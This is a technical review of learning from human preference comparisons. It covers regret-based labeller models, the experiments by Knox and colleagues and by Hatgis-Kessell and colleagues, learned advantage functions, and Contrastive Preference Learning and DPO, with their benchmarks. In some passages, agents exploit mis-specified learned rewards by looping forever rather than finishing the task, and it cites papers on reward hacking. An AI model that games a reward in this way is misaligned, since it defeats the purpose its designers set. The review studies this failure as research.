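| 362 | Always, with both models | 0.043 |
| 906 or 1,812 | Always, with both models | Not tested |

The regret model's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer answers. With about 180 comparisons, the work of five participants, both models were above the 0.9 threshold and so were good enough for this task, although the regret model's policies had slightly higher returns in nearly every case. The regret model also did at least as well as the expected return and logistic-linear models at every data size, even though the logistic-linear model predicted the answers better.

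These results include the second round of comparisons. With the first round alone, partial return scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while regret scored 0.999. Removing only the pairs with segments that end early produced the same two scores. A score as low as −12.7 would be expected from an agent that avoids finishing and keeps losing reward on every move.

This is the largest difference in the study, but also the easiest to remove. Adding a few hundred comparisons of the right kind and fixing the reward at zero after the task ends brought partial return up to near-optimal performance. The regret model did not depend on such comparisons, whereas anyone using partial return has to know that they are necessary.

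Knox and colleagues also tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same rewards. At two of the seven data sizes, partial return failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as regret, and regret also did better at a third. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that rewards learned through regret transfer better to new maps.

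### What the design favoured

Several features of the study made it easier for people to judge by regret. The participants knew exactly what everything was worth, could see the whole map and had driven on it, so they could work out roughly where a segment was leading. The instruction to maximise the van's financial outcome also directed their attention beyond the three moves on the screen to the whole delivery. A labeller watching a robot arm isn't told what each outcome is worth and may not know what the robot could have done instead.

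The filtering left only 35% of the people recruited. It doesn't obviously favour one model over the other, since both models strongly predict that people will avoid the sheep. But a developer who hires labellers without such a filter should expect noisier answers than these.

The learned policies are also harder to compare fairly because only the regret learner had the map and the 70 ready-made policies to help it interpret each answer. Some of regret's advantage with small datasets may come from this extra knowledge and not from a better description of people. This objection applies less to the comparison of prediction losses, because both formulas used the true rewards and the researchers fitted only a scaling factor to each.

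The prediction results are good evidence that people in this task considered more than the rewards in the segment. They are weaker evidence for the exact form of regret, because the weight on the start state was low. They also come from a single map with no randomness, and from the team that proposed the model.

### Moving people towards regret

If people follow the regret model only partly, a developer could change the model or try to change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two colleagues tried to change the answers in a study first released in January 2025 and revised in April 2026. They tested three ways of influencing labellers: showing them the regret or partial return of each segment, teaching them to calculate one of these measures, and rewording the question. A control group received none of these interventions.

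The table shows how often people chose the segment that was better according to each model. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group that the researchers tried to move towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Agreement with regret | Agreement with partial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | About 40 | 55.9% → 75.8% | 48.6% → 75.3% |
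| Training, same task | 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | 53.7% → 75.5% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | 60.0% → 86.3% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | 54.8% → 65.2% |

Displaying regret had the largest effect. Participants saw the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the moves shown, and the difference between them, which the interface called "opportunity cost". The researchers did not tell them to use these numbers. The method is impractical because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the system is supposed to learn, but the result shows that people are willing to judge by regret when it is calculated for them.

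Training was also effective within the training task itself. Participants learned, through practice with feedback, to work out the "biggest possible final score", which is the reward so far plus the most the van could still earn. The researchers then asked them which path had the higher such score. Participants mostly agreed with this standard, rating it 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 among people trained in partial return. However, the groups may have differed in more than their training, because the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group for poor understanding or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret.

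In the new task, training in regret had no effect. Besides citing the fatigue mentioned earlier, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the control group already agreed with regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. That explanation is not very convincing. The group trained in partial return reached 86% agreement with its model, so agreement with regret had room to rise above 73%.

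The researchers voted on several candidates for the reworded question and chose "Which path reflects better decision-making?" This wording had no detectable effect on agreement with regret, possibly because people already understood the control group's question, "Which path do you prefer?", as a question about good decisions. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" did move people towards partial return.

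The four control groups also provide a check on the 2022 finding. Without any prompting, people's choices in every group fit regret better than partial return. The control group for the display experiment closely resembles the 2022 dataset, with 42 people in a first round and eight people and 375 comparisons in a second, so it may not be new evidence. The other three groups are new but small, and they compared only segments that start in the same state, where regret and expected return make identical predictions. Their results confirm that people consider where a segment leads, but can't show whether they also account for where it started.

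### Results in a task with chance

Another experiment used the delivery task with random tunnel exits. Each group of ten people answered one of three questions. When nothing was done to influence people, their answers agreed with regret in 65.9% of cases and with change-in-expected-return, the version that includes luck, in 67.8%. This difference is too small, in a group of ten, to show whether people were judging decisions or results.

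The question about better decision-making lowered agreement with regret to 61.2%, though the change was not statistically significant. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage judgments that include luck. Agreement with the model that includes luck rose only to 69.4%, which was also not significant. But the same question significantly improved the regret model's prediction loss, which the researchers had not intended. No wording has yet reliably moved people towards regret, and the researchers think others are worth trying.

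### Effects on the learned rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained the 2022 algorithm on each group's answers. With the regret model, answers from people who had seen regret values or had learned to calculate regret led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's answers. Rewording the question had the same effect in the task without chance. In the task with tunnels, rewording helped with larger datasets but made no difference or made results worse with smaller ones.

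The researchers judged these effects by comparing curves, without statistical tests, and some of the improvements are hard to explain. The learned rewards improved after people were trained in regret for the new task and after the question was reworded, but neither intervention had measurably changed how well people's answers fitted the regret model. The improvements could reflect changes that the measures of fit didn't detect, or just differences between small groups.

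Training people in partial return had the opposite result in the original task. Their answers fitted the partial return model much better, but the rewards learned from them were often poor. The researchers had mostly used random segments instead of selecting them carefully as in 2022. Adding 50 simulated comparisons in which one segment reached the destination early improved the results considerably. Training people to follow a preference model is therefore of limited use if the chosen pairs lack the information the model needs.

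### Later uses of the finding

Several later papers build on the 2022 result without testing it on new labellers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it as a reason not to simulate labels by comparing the partial returns of short segments. Its simulated labellers instead compare the total rewards of complete trajectories. The partial-return and regret models agree on these comparisons if nothing happens by chance and both trajectories share a start state and an end state. However, using complete trajectories makes it harder to learn which moves made one trajectory better than another. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes regret-based labels in its tests, but computes them from optimal advantages.

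*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, includes human answers that conflict with partial return. Five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it, as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring clip can still look clumsy or indirect. They may have been judging the quality of the robot's decisions, as the regret model assumes, or they may equally have cared about smooth movement, which the reward function left out. The paper did not fit a regret model to the answers, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

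## Learning the advantage function directly

The 2022 algorithm requires a lot of computation because it searches for a reward function and must work out the advantages that follow from each candidate. In 2023, Knox and colleagues pointed out that a learning system can fit the advantages directly and act on them without learning a reward function.

### One function for both preference models

Both preference models give every transition in a segment a number, add the numbers up and put the totals into the logistic rule. If g is the function that supplies the number, then

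P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σ g over σ₁ − Σ g over σ₂)

The function g is the reward if the labeller follows partial return, and the optimal advantage A\* if the labeller follows regret. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so a developer who runs ordinary reward-learning code on regret-based labels gets an estimate of A\*, even if it is named a reward in the code.

The simplest way to use this estimate is to act greedily, taking the action with the highest g in each state. V\* is the same for every action in a state, so the action with the highest advantage also has the highest Q\*. Small errors in g often don't change which action ranks highest. In the grid cell three steps from the goal, the true advantages are 0, −1 and −2. If the estimates are 0.3, −0.9 and −1.8, the agent still heads for the goal.

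This method doesn't need known features, a model of the environment or a set of ready-made policies, and it has no planning step after training. It uses a discount factor only to weight the steps within a segment. The labeller's answers already reflect the later consequences that the 2022 algorithm computed with successor features.

However, the system must estimate more values from the comparisons. A table of advantages for a grid of 100 cells has 400 entries, whereas the 2022 algorithm had six weights to fit in the delivery task. Knox and colleagues used 100,000 simulated comparisons in one of their experiments. A neural network could need fewer comparisons by generalising between similar states.

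### Losing the reward function

An advantage function records which actions are good in one environment, but not why they are good, so an agent that acts greedily on it would keep pushing the locked door in the building with two corridors.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found the same weakness when learning from demonstrations. They call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it measures each action against the optimal policy for the training environment. In several of their experiments, an agent trained on it just imitated the expert and failed when the environment changed. Their remedy, which greedy use of g lacks, is to learn the advantage as the sum of a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, the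 learned reward matches the true one up to a constant.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want a reward function for this reason, or so that an agent can keep improving from the long-term results of its own actions. Learning one from regret-based labels again requires the extra computation of the 2022 algorithm.

### Using the exact advantage as a reward

Most systems do not use g greedily. They treat it as a reward function and run reinforcement learning on it. If the labels follow regret, this is a mistake, but Knox and colleagues proved that it does no harm when g equals the optimal advantage exactly:

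1. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no action has a positive reward and no policy can collect a total above 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action collects a total of 0, so the best possible value of every state is 0.
3. The Q-value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. That value is 0, so the Q-value equals the reward, and the action with the highest reward is the best one.

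The argument works for any reward function whose maximum is zero in every state, whatever the discount factor. The optimal policies under such a function are the greedy ones, and for the optimal advantage these are also the optimal policies of the original task. (Undiscounted tasks in which wasting time costs nothing are again an exception.)

Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, but it is easier than usual if used, because the exact advantages are the original rewards after shaping with V\*. An agent can tell immediately whether an action was a mistake, before seeing its consequences. In 100 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that improves its estimates of Q\* by trial and error, learned faster from both exact and learned advantages than from the true rewards. Acting greedily on the learned advantages did better still, since it required no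 trial and error. The comparison with the true rewards may somewhat overstate the benefit of advantages, because the researchers had tuned Q-learning on ten learned advantage functions already known to produce optimal policies.

### Loops and estimation errors

The proof requires a maximum of exactly zero in every state, and training does not guarantee this. Comparisons of equal-length segments leave a constant in g undetermined, as they do for rewards under partial return. The grid shows what can happen if an agent then treats g as a reward:

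| Constant added to the true advantages | Towards the goal | Into a wall | Away from the goal | One step away and back | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | Reaches the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Reaches the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Never finishes |

With a constant of 1.5, the agent gains 0.5 each time it walks into a wall, and it can do so forever. A greedy agent reaches the goal in all three cases, because the constant doesn't change the order of the actions. Here the error does no damage until it exceeds 1, the amount the agent loses by wasting a step in the least harmful way.

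In practice, errors also vary from state to state. Knox and colleagues therefore consider loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state, and look for the loop with the highest total of g. In an undiscounted task without chance, the sign of this total determines whether the agent finishes:

- If the total is positive, the agent can repeat the loop for an unlimited return, so it avoids finishing.
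- If the total is negative, every loop loses reward. Continuing forever would cost an unlimited amount, so the agent finishes, even if it has to end the task in failure.

Discounting weakens both effects. Whether they are harmful depends on the true task:

| Highest loop total | Task in which finishing is best | Task in which continuing forever is best |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy use does at least as well | Treating g as a reward does at least as well |
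| Negative | Treating g as a reward does at least as well | Greedy use does at least as well |

The corresponding table swaps the two methods, which contradicts the paper's explanation and appears to be a mistake.

To test the prediction, Knox and colleagues used 90 very small grid worlds of 3 to 10 cells. Finishing was best in 60 of them. In the other 30, each ordinary step had a reward of +1, so it was best to continue forever. For each grid, they trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated regret-based comparisons, with segments of one or two steps and with or without labelling mistakes, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two ways of using g performed equally well in 1,005 runs and differed in 75. The predicted method did better in 73 of those 75. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal and the difference was small.

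The prediction came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used to test it, so the test is not independent. The agreement is still convincing because the prediction follows from simple arithmetic about repeated rewards. A difference appeared in 7% of runs, but this is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in larger tasks. No one knows what makes the highest loop total positive or negative after training, so a developer cannot tell in advance which way an agent will err.

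In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone had already found a similar problem with direct praise and criticism, which they called the "positive circuits" problem. People had pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 to train agents to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each of 19 trainers' feedback and ran reinforcement learning on each model. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The five agents they watched were going round in circuits. Trainers usually give more praise than criticism, so some circuits have a positive total reward.

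The agent performed best when it considered only the immediate reward (γ = 0), which amounts to using the feedback greedily. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that worked this way and may have adapted their feedback to those agents.

### Bringing the maximum closer to zero

One remedy is to subtract the highest value of g in each state from all the values in that state, so that the maximum is zero everywhere. With this change, Knox and colleagues found no difference between the two ways of using g in 90 grid worlds. They advise against it in practice. A developer who is sure that the labels follow regret can have the agent take the action with the highest g in each state, and if the labels follow partial return, the subtraction can ruin a correct reward function. In the earlier choice between taking 5 now and waiting one step for 8, subtraction changes the reward for taking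 the 5 to 0, for waiting to −5 and for collecting the 8 to 0, so the agent no longer waits.

A less drastic fix is to include steps in the absorbing state, with g fixed at zero. A labeller who follows regret judges an optimal step and a step in the absorbing state to be equally good, since both have zero regret. Training on such comparisons therefore moves g's value for the best action towards zero.

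In 30 larger grid worlds, these steps moved the maximum values significantly closer to zero, especially with more data, but the values didn't reach zero. Treating g as a reward worked poorly without these steps and much better with them. The steps hardly affected performance when g was used greedily. (The graph captions seem to swap the two methods, but the main text is clear.) Some bias towards or against finishing remained even with these steps.

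These results suggest why methods based on partial return often work well even if people do not judge by partial return. With regret-based labels, such methods learn a rough advantage function, and treating it as a reward often produces the right behaviour. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the partial return model is safe, because an arbitrary bias for or against finishing remains. Their tests also used simulated labellers who followed regret exactly, while the people in the 2022 study followed it only partly.

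### Fine-tuning language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from these rankings to score responses. During reinforcement learning, each episode ended after the language model wrote one response to a prompt and received its score. Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as one action in a longer conversation. If the score is a reward, choosing the highest-scoring response implies a discount factor of zero, which is a strange choice for a chatbot. But if the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the response's effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is right for any discount factor.

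The algorithm is the same under the partial return and regret readings, so its success cannot show which is correct. The readings would lead to different algorithms if annotators compared stretches of several responses. *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023) notes that, with a discount factor of zero, the partial return model would then ignore every response after the first, whereas the regret model would count them all. Knox calls the claim that annotators judge by regret a hypothesis. The argument reinterprets the training method and does not test what annotators do.

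Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) support the mathematical side of this reading in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. They show that training on single responses can improve a whole conversation if the score is a Q-value for the conversation, and that Q\* would give an optimal policy. Q\* and the optimal advantage rank the responses to a given prompt in the same order. But the scores in the paper come from recorded conversation outcomes, not from annotators' comparisons.

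There is also some evidence against the advantage reading. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on single responses tend to answer a vague request immediately when a clarifying question would serve the user better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) likewise describes such training as favouring the immediate turn over the whole conversation. Training on accurate optimal advantages should not have this effect. But Wu and colleagues computed the single-response rewards in their experiments with a language-model judge and task metrics, so the results don't show how human annotators treat a clarifying question. The regret-based language-model experiments by Kim and colleagues don't show this either, since their comparisons came from a synthetic dataset and from the correctness of answers to mathematics problems.

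## Learning a policy directly from comparisons

A learned advantage function can be wrong by a constant, and a large enough constant makes an agent avoid finishing its task. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removes this weakness by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. Its method, CPL, works without a learned reward function or reinforcement learning. It trains a network much as one would train an image classifier, by making the recorded preferences more probable.

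### From advantages to action probabilities

CPL relies on the link between advantages and policies in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. If α is the weight of the reward for randomness, the value of a state is

V\*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q\*(s,a)/α)

where the sum runs over all actions. Subtracting V\* from each Q\* gives a condition on the advantages:

Σ exp(A\*(s,a)/α) = 1

The terms in this sum are the probabilities that the optimal policy gives to the actions, so A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s).

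A system could learn an advantage function that meets this condition in every state. With continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, the sum becomes an integral, and Hejna and colleagues consider the condition intractable to enforce on a large network. A policy network meets it automatically because its output is a probability distribution. Adding a constant to every log-probability would mean the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the network can't represent that shift.

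Replacing A\* in the regret model gives each segment a score that depends only on the policy:

f(σ) = α Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)

The logistic rule and the cross-entropy loss stay the same.

Suppose that α and γ are both 1 and that the current policy gives these probabilities to the actions in two segments:

| Segment | First action | Second action | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
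| Rejected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The predicted probability of the labeller's answer is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80, which adds 0.22 to the loss. If training raises the 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the 0.2 to 0.1, the predicted probability rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.11. The system doesn't need to estimate what happens after the segments end, because the labeller's answer is supposed to reflect that already.

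A smaller α makes the learned policy more deterministic. With α = 0.1, the policy in the table would give the answer a probability of only 0.53. The products would have to differ by a factor of about a million, instead of 4, to raise that probability to 0.80.

### Consistency and convergence

Hejna and colleagues prove that the policy CPL learns always corresponds to a valid advantage function, however little data there is. Let π̂ be the learned policy and suppose the reward for each action is α log π̂(a|s). An agent that follows some policy π receives this reward plus a bonus for randomness, −α log π(a|s). On average, the two add up to −α times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π̂, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is zero if the policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π̂ is optimal for this reward function.

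This guarantee doesn't show that the rewards are anything like the labeller's, because the argument works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including a completely random one. It does ensure that the learned advantages are the optimal advantages of some reward function, which may not be true of freely fitted advantage functions.

The second result is that CPL recovers the labeller's optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from a labeller who follows the regret model. A short version of the argument starts from the error d(s,a), the difference between α log π̂(a|s) and the true A\*(s,a):

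1. With unlimited data, the learned policy predicts every probability exactly. The gap between any two segments' scores is therefore correct, so the total error Σ γ^t d(s_t,a_t) is the same for every segment.
2. Take two segments that differ only in their last action. Since their total errors are equal, the error on the last step can't depend on the action.
3. If the error were positive for every action in a state, the learned probabilities there would add up to more than 1. If it were negative, they would add up to less. The error on the last step is therefore zero.
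4. The same reasoning then applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first.

Hejna and colleagues reach this conclusion by summing equations over all possible last actions. Their proof as written requires γ = 1, because with discounting the terms no longer add up to 1. Comparing two last actions avoids this restriction.

The 2022 identifiability theorem guarantees only the right set of optimal policies. The CPL theorem also guarantees recovery of how bad each wrong action is, but it requires the exact logistic rule and the right α, whereas the 2022 proof needs only the correct ranking of segments. Suppose that an optimal policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, and that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. With α = 1, CPL would learn probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. The better action is still more likely, but the agent would choose the worse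 one more than three times as often as the optimal policy does.

### Direct Preference Optimization as a special case

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which every segment has one step and both segments start in the same state. The state is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

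If the task ends after one step, the optimal advantage of a response is its reward minus V\*. Both responses have the same V\*, so it cancels, and the regret and partial return models make the same predictions. Language-model training usually also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model μ, which changes the relation between advantage and policy to

A\*(s,a) = α log [π\*(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

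Putting this into the regret model gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log logistic(α log [π(a⁺|s) / μ(a⁺|s)] − α log [π(a⁻|s) / μ(a⁻|s)])

Here a⁺ is the preferred response and a⁻ is the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of a⁺ and halved that of a⁻, and α is 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers a⁺ to a⁻ is 0.80.

As with InstructGPT, the success of DPO doesn't show that people judge by regret. Hejna and colleagues suggest applying CPL to comparisons between stretches of conversation that each contain several responses. CPL would add up the log-ratios of the responses in each stretch. In 2023, they knew of no dataset of such comparisons.

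### Optimal segments that no longer tie

In the original model of Knox and colleagues, every optimal segment has a regret of zero, so the labeller has no preference between any two of them. Replacing A\* with α log π\* changes this. A maximum-entropy policy divides its probability among equally good actions, and each then scores below zero:

| Situation | Probability of each optimal action | Score with α = 1 |
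|---|---|---|
| Only one possible action | 1 | 0 |
| Two equally good actions | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Four equally good actions | 0.25 | −1.39 |

Suppose one two-step segment shows a robot in a narrow corridor where it can only go forward, and another shows it choosing between two equally good directions at each step. The segments score 0 and −1.39, so under CPL, the labeller prefers the corridor segment with probability 0.80, although the robot makes no mistake in either. A mistake can also score higher than an optimal action. If the optimal policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the worse one scores −0.92, while choosing one of four equally good actions scores −1.39.

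The gap arises because V\* includes the reward for randomness that the agent can expect before it chooses. A state with several good actions has a higher V\*, and any definite action falls short of it. A smaller α reduces this shortfall, but it accumulates over long segments. With α = 0.1, the shortfall is only 0.07 for each choice between two equally good actions, but over 64 steps it totals 4.4, enough to make the predicted preference for a corridor 0.99.

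Measuring probabilities against a reference policy doesn't always remove the effect. With a reference policy that picks each of four actions with equal probability, an optimal action scores 1.39 if it is the only optimal one and 0.69 if there are two.

Hejna and colleagues avoided the problem in their robot experiments by using a simpler policy. The network outputs one preferred action for each state, and the log-probability of any other action falls with its squared distance from the preferred one. The best action therefore scores 0 in every state, and optimal segments tie again. However, such a policy can't represent two good but different actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. If the preferred action lies halfway between them, the robot will hit the obstacle.

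### Many policies with the same loss

Real datasets cover only some of the actions an agent could take. Hejna and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example that has one state and three actions. Labellers compare only the first two actions and choose each half the time. The loss is lowest when these two actions have equal probabilities, but it doesn't depend on how large those probabilities are. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore has the same loss as one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which usually takes the third action even though it never appears in the comparisons.

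If labellers always choose the first action over the second, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's grows. The implied advantage of the second action then tends to minus infinity. In larger tasks, state-action pairs usually far outnumber comparisons, so many policies fit the data equally well.

To favour actions that appear in the data, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

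P = logistic(f(σ⁺) − λ f(σ⁻))

They adapted this change from a 2023 method by An and colleagues. Without it, raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. With it, the same change lowers the loss, because the rejected segment counts for less. For the two policies above, with α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the results are these:

| Policy | Loss without λ | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
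|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.69 | 1.43 |

Training now favours the policy that stays with familiar actions, but this introduces a small bias. Suppose there are two actions and the labeller chooses the first 80% of the time. With unlimited data and α = 1, the original loss gives that action a probability of 0.80, while λ = 0.5 gives it about 0.83. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to the version of CPL the researchers recommend in practice.

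They also start training with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions regardless of the labels. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They suspect it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful.

### What CPL needs besides comparisons

CPL removes most of the requirements of the 2022 algorithm, which estimated values with successor features:

| Requirement | 2022 algorithm | CPL |
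|---|---|---|
| Features that make up the reward | Yes | No |
| Knowledge or experience of the environment's dynamics | Yes | No |
| A set of ready-made policies | Yes | No |
| Planning after training | Yes | No |
| A discount factor | Yes | Yes |
| A weight for randomness, α | No | Yes |
| Comparisons that cover the relevant actions | Partly | Yes |

The 2022 algorithm needs less coverage because a few weights determine the rewards everywhere, whereas CPL depends on the policy network to generalise. Hejna and colleagues used γ = 1 in their tests, with α between 0.1 and 0.2. They list the unknown discount factor as a limitation, since a labeller would find it hard to communicate. They also warn that long segments use a lot of memory because each update processes every step of both segments.

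CPL, like greedy use of a learned advantage function, produces no reward function that the developer could reuse if the environment changes. It also does not account for which policy produced the segments. Cho and colleagues later addressed this omission.

### Robot tasks with simulated labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. For each task, they trained a mediocre policy, recorded 2,500 episodes with random noise added to its actions, and cut segments of 64 steps from the recordings. One kind of dataset had 2,500 segments with labels for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in total, and the other had 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs. No person could label 3.1 million pairs, and even sorting 2,500 segments from best to worst would take about 25,000 error-free comparisons.

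The labels came from an expert policy that succeeded every time, together with its Q-function. The researchers calculated regret from the rewards in each segment and the estimated values at its start and end. They also tried three other ways of estimating the advantages. The four methods are equivalent in theory but produced different labels, and the researchers chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. If estimates from an expert with full access to the simulator are this inconsistent, people's answers are unlikely to match the exact formula closely.

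The main competitor was P-IQL, which learns a reward function from the comparisons and then trains a policy on the same recordings with implicit Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for recorded data. The table shows success rates in per cent when the agent received exact measurements of its surroundings:

| Task | Recorded behaviour | P-IQL, all pairs | CPL, all pairs | P-IQL, 10,000 pairs | CPL, 10,000 pairs |
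|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 49.6 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 43.6 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

CPL did better on every task with all pairs and on five of six with 10,000 pairs. Two other methods did worse on average. Imitating all the segments and then only the preferred ones succeeded about 51% of the time on both datasets. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in language-model training, averaged about 60% success, even though it collected 3.84 million extra simulator steps.

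The gap between CPL and P-IQL was smaller when the agent saw only camera images. CPL averaged 64.5% against 61.5% for P-IQL with all pairs, and 65.4% against 64.9% with 10,000 pairs. The researchers suggest that randomly shifting the images, a standard training technique, helped P-IQL estimate values. CPL still trained faster, taking 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 on the same graphics card, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

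In another test, the researchers fixed the number of segments at 5,000 and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons improved CPL on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward network, which they had tuned for 10,000 comparisons, did not fit the larger datasets well.

These experiments measure the benefit of skipping reinforcement learning. They don't compare regret with partial return as a way to interpret the labels, because P-IQL, like the reward-learning methods described earlier, learns an approximate advantage function from regret-based labels and treats it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal maximum-entropy policy if the advantages are exact. The experiments also don't test whether people follow the regret model, because the labels came from that model.

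*Contrastive Preference Learning* reports each method's highest score from regular tests during training, after averaging over neighbouring tests and several runs. This helps methods that overfit. The paper describes the measure as a compromise, since supervised methods such as CPL can get worse if training continues too long, while P-IQL takes longer to settle. Developers can only stop at the best point if they can try out the policy during training.

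### Human labels for simulated walkers and hoppers

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons that Kim and colleagues published in 2023. These covered four datasets of a simulated two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, with 100 labels for each of the two "expert" datasets and 500 for each of the two "replay" datasets. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Kim and colleagues' method, Preference Transformer, learns a reward function with a network that can use earlier steps in a segment.

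| Dataset | Labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset, about level with the best method on another and far behind on a third. Because there were so few labels, the researchers first trained a separate model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The results therefore depend on that model as well as on CPL.

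Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on the walker's replay data because the labels didn't follow regret. Kim and colleagues had told them that a single person labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance. The explanation is plausible, but it is untested because they did not fit either preference model to the labels.

### Later comparisons with few labels

Two papers from June 2026 tested CPL with far fewer simulated labels than the 10,000 or more it had in 2023. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, used 50 or 500 comparisons for each of ten MetaWorld tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only ten comparisons per task, on four MetaWorld tasks and the four walker and hopper datasets. The table puts their averages beside those from the human labels of 2023:

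| Tasks | Labels per task | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten MetaWorld tasks | 50, simulated | 48.9 | 42.9 |
| Ten MetaWorld tasks | 500, simulated | 70.7 | 67.6 |
| Four MetaWorld tasks | 10, simulated | 31.0 | 42.4 |
| Walker and hopper | 10, mostly simulated | 65.3 | 26.8 |
| Walker and hopper | 100 or 500, human | 80.1 | 84.8 |

With 50 labels, CPL did worse than behaviour cloning, which averaged 46.2% without using the labels. This is surprising because Taranovic and colleagues ranked segments by the log-probabilities that an expert policy gave to the actions in them, which is the quantity CPL fits. They used the settings that the CPL researchers had recommended, which may not suit such small datasets.

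The labels in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* came mostly from the true rewards, so they don't follow the regret model. The paper concludes that methods with an explicit reward model cope better with few labels. Its averages mostly support this. On each group of tasks, four of the five existing reward-model methods it tested did better than CPL. The exceptions were P-IQL on MetaWorld and APPO on the walker and hopper. The paper's CPL results for the walker and hopper differ from those from 2023, probably partly because Hejna's team generated extra labels with a prediction model.

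Taranovic and colleagues also collected human labels. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of segments for two tasks, and the researchers trained one policy on each person's answers. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Task | Behaviour cloning | P-IQL | CPL | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 44.7 | 53.2 | 47.5 | 56.2 |
| Door Open | 73.6 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 86.0 |

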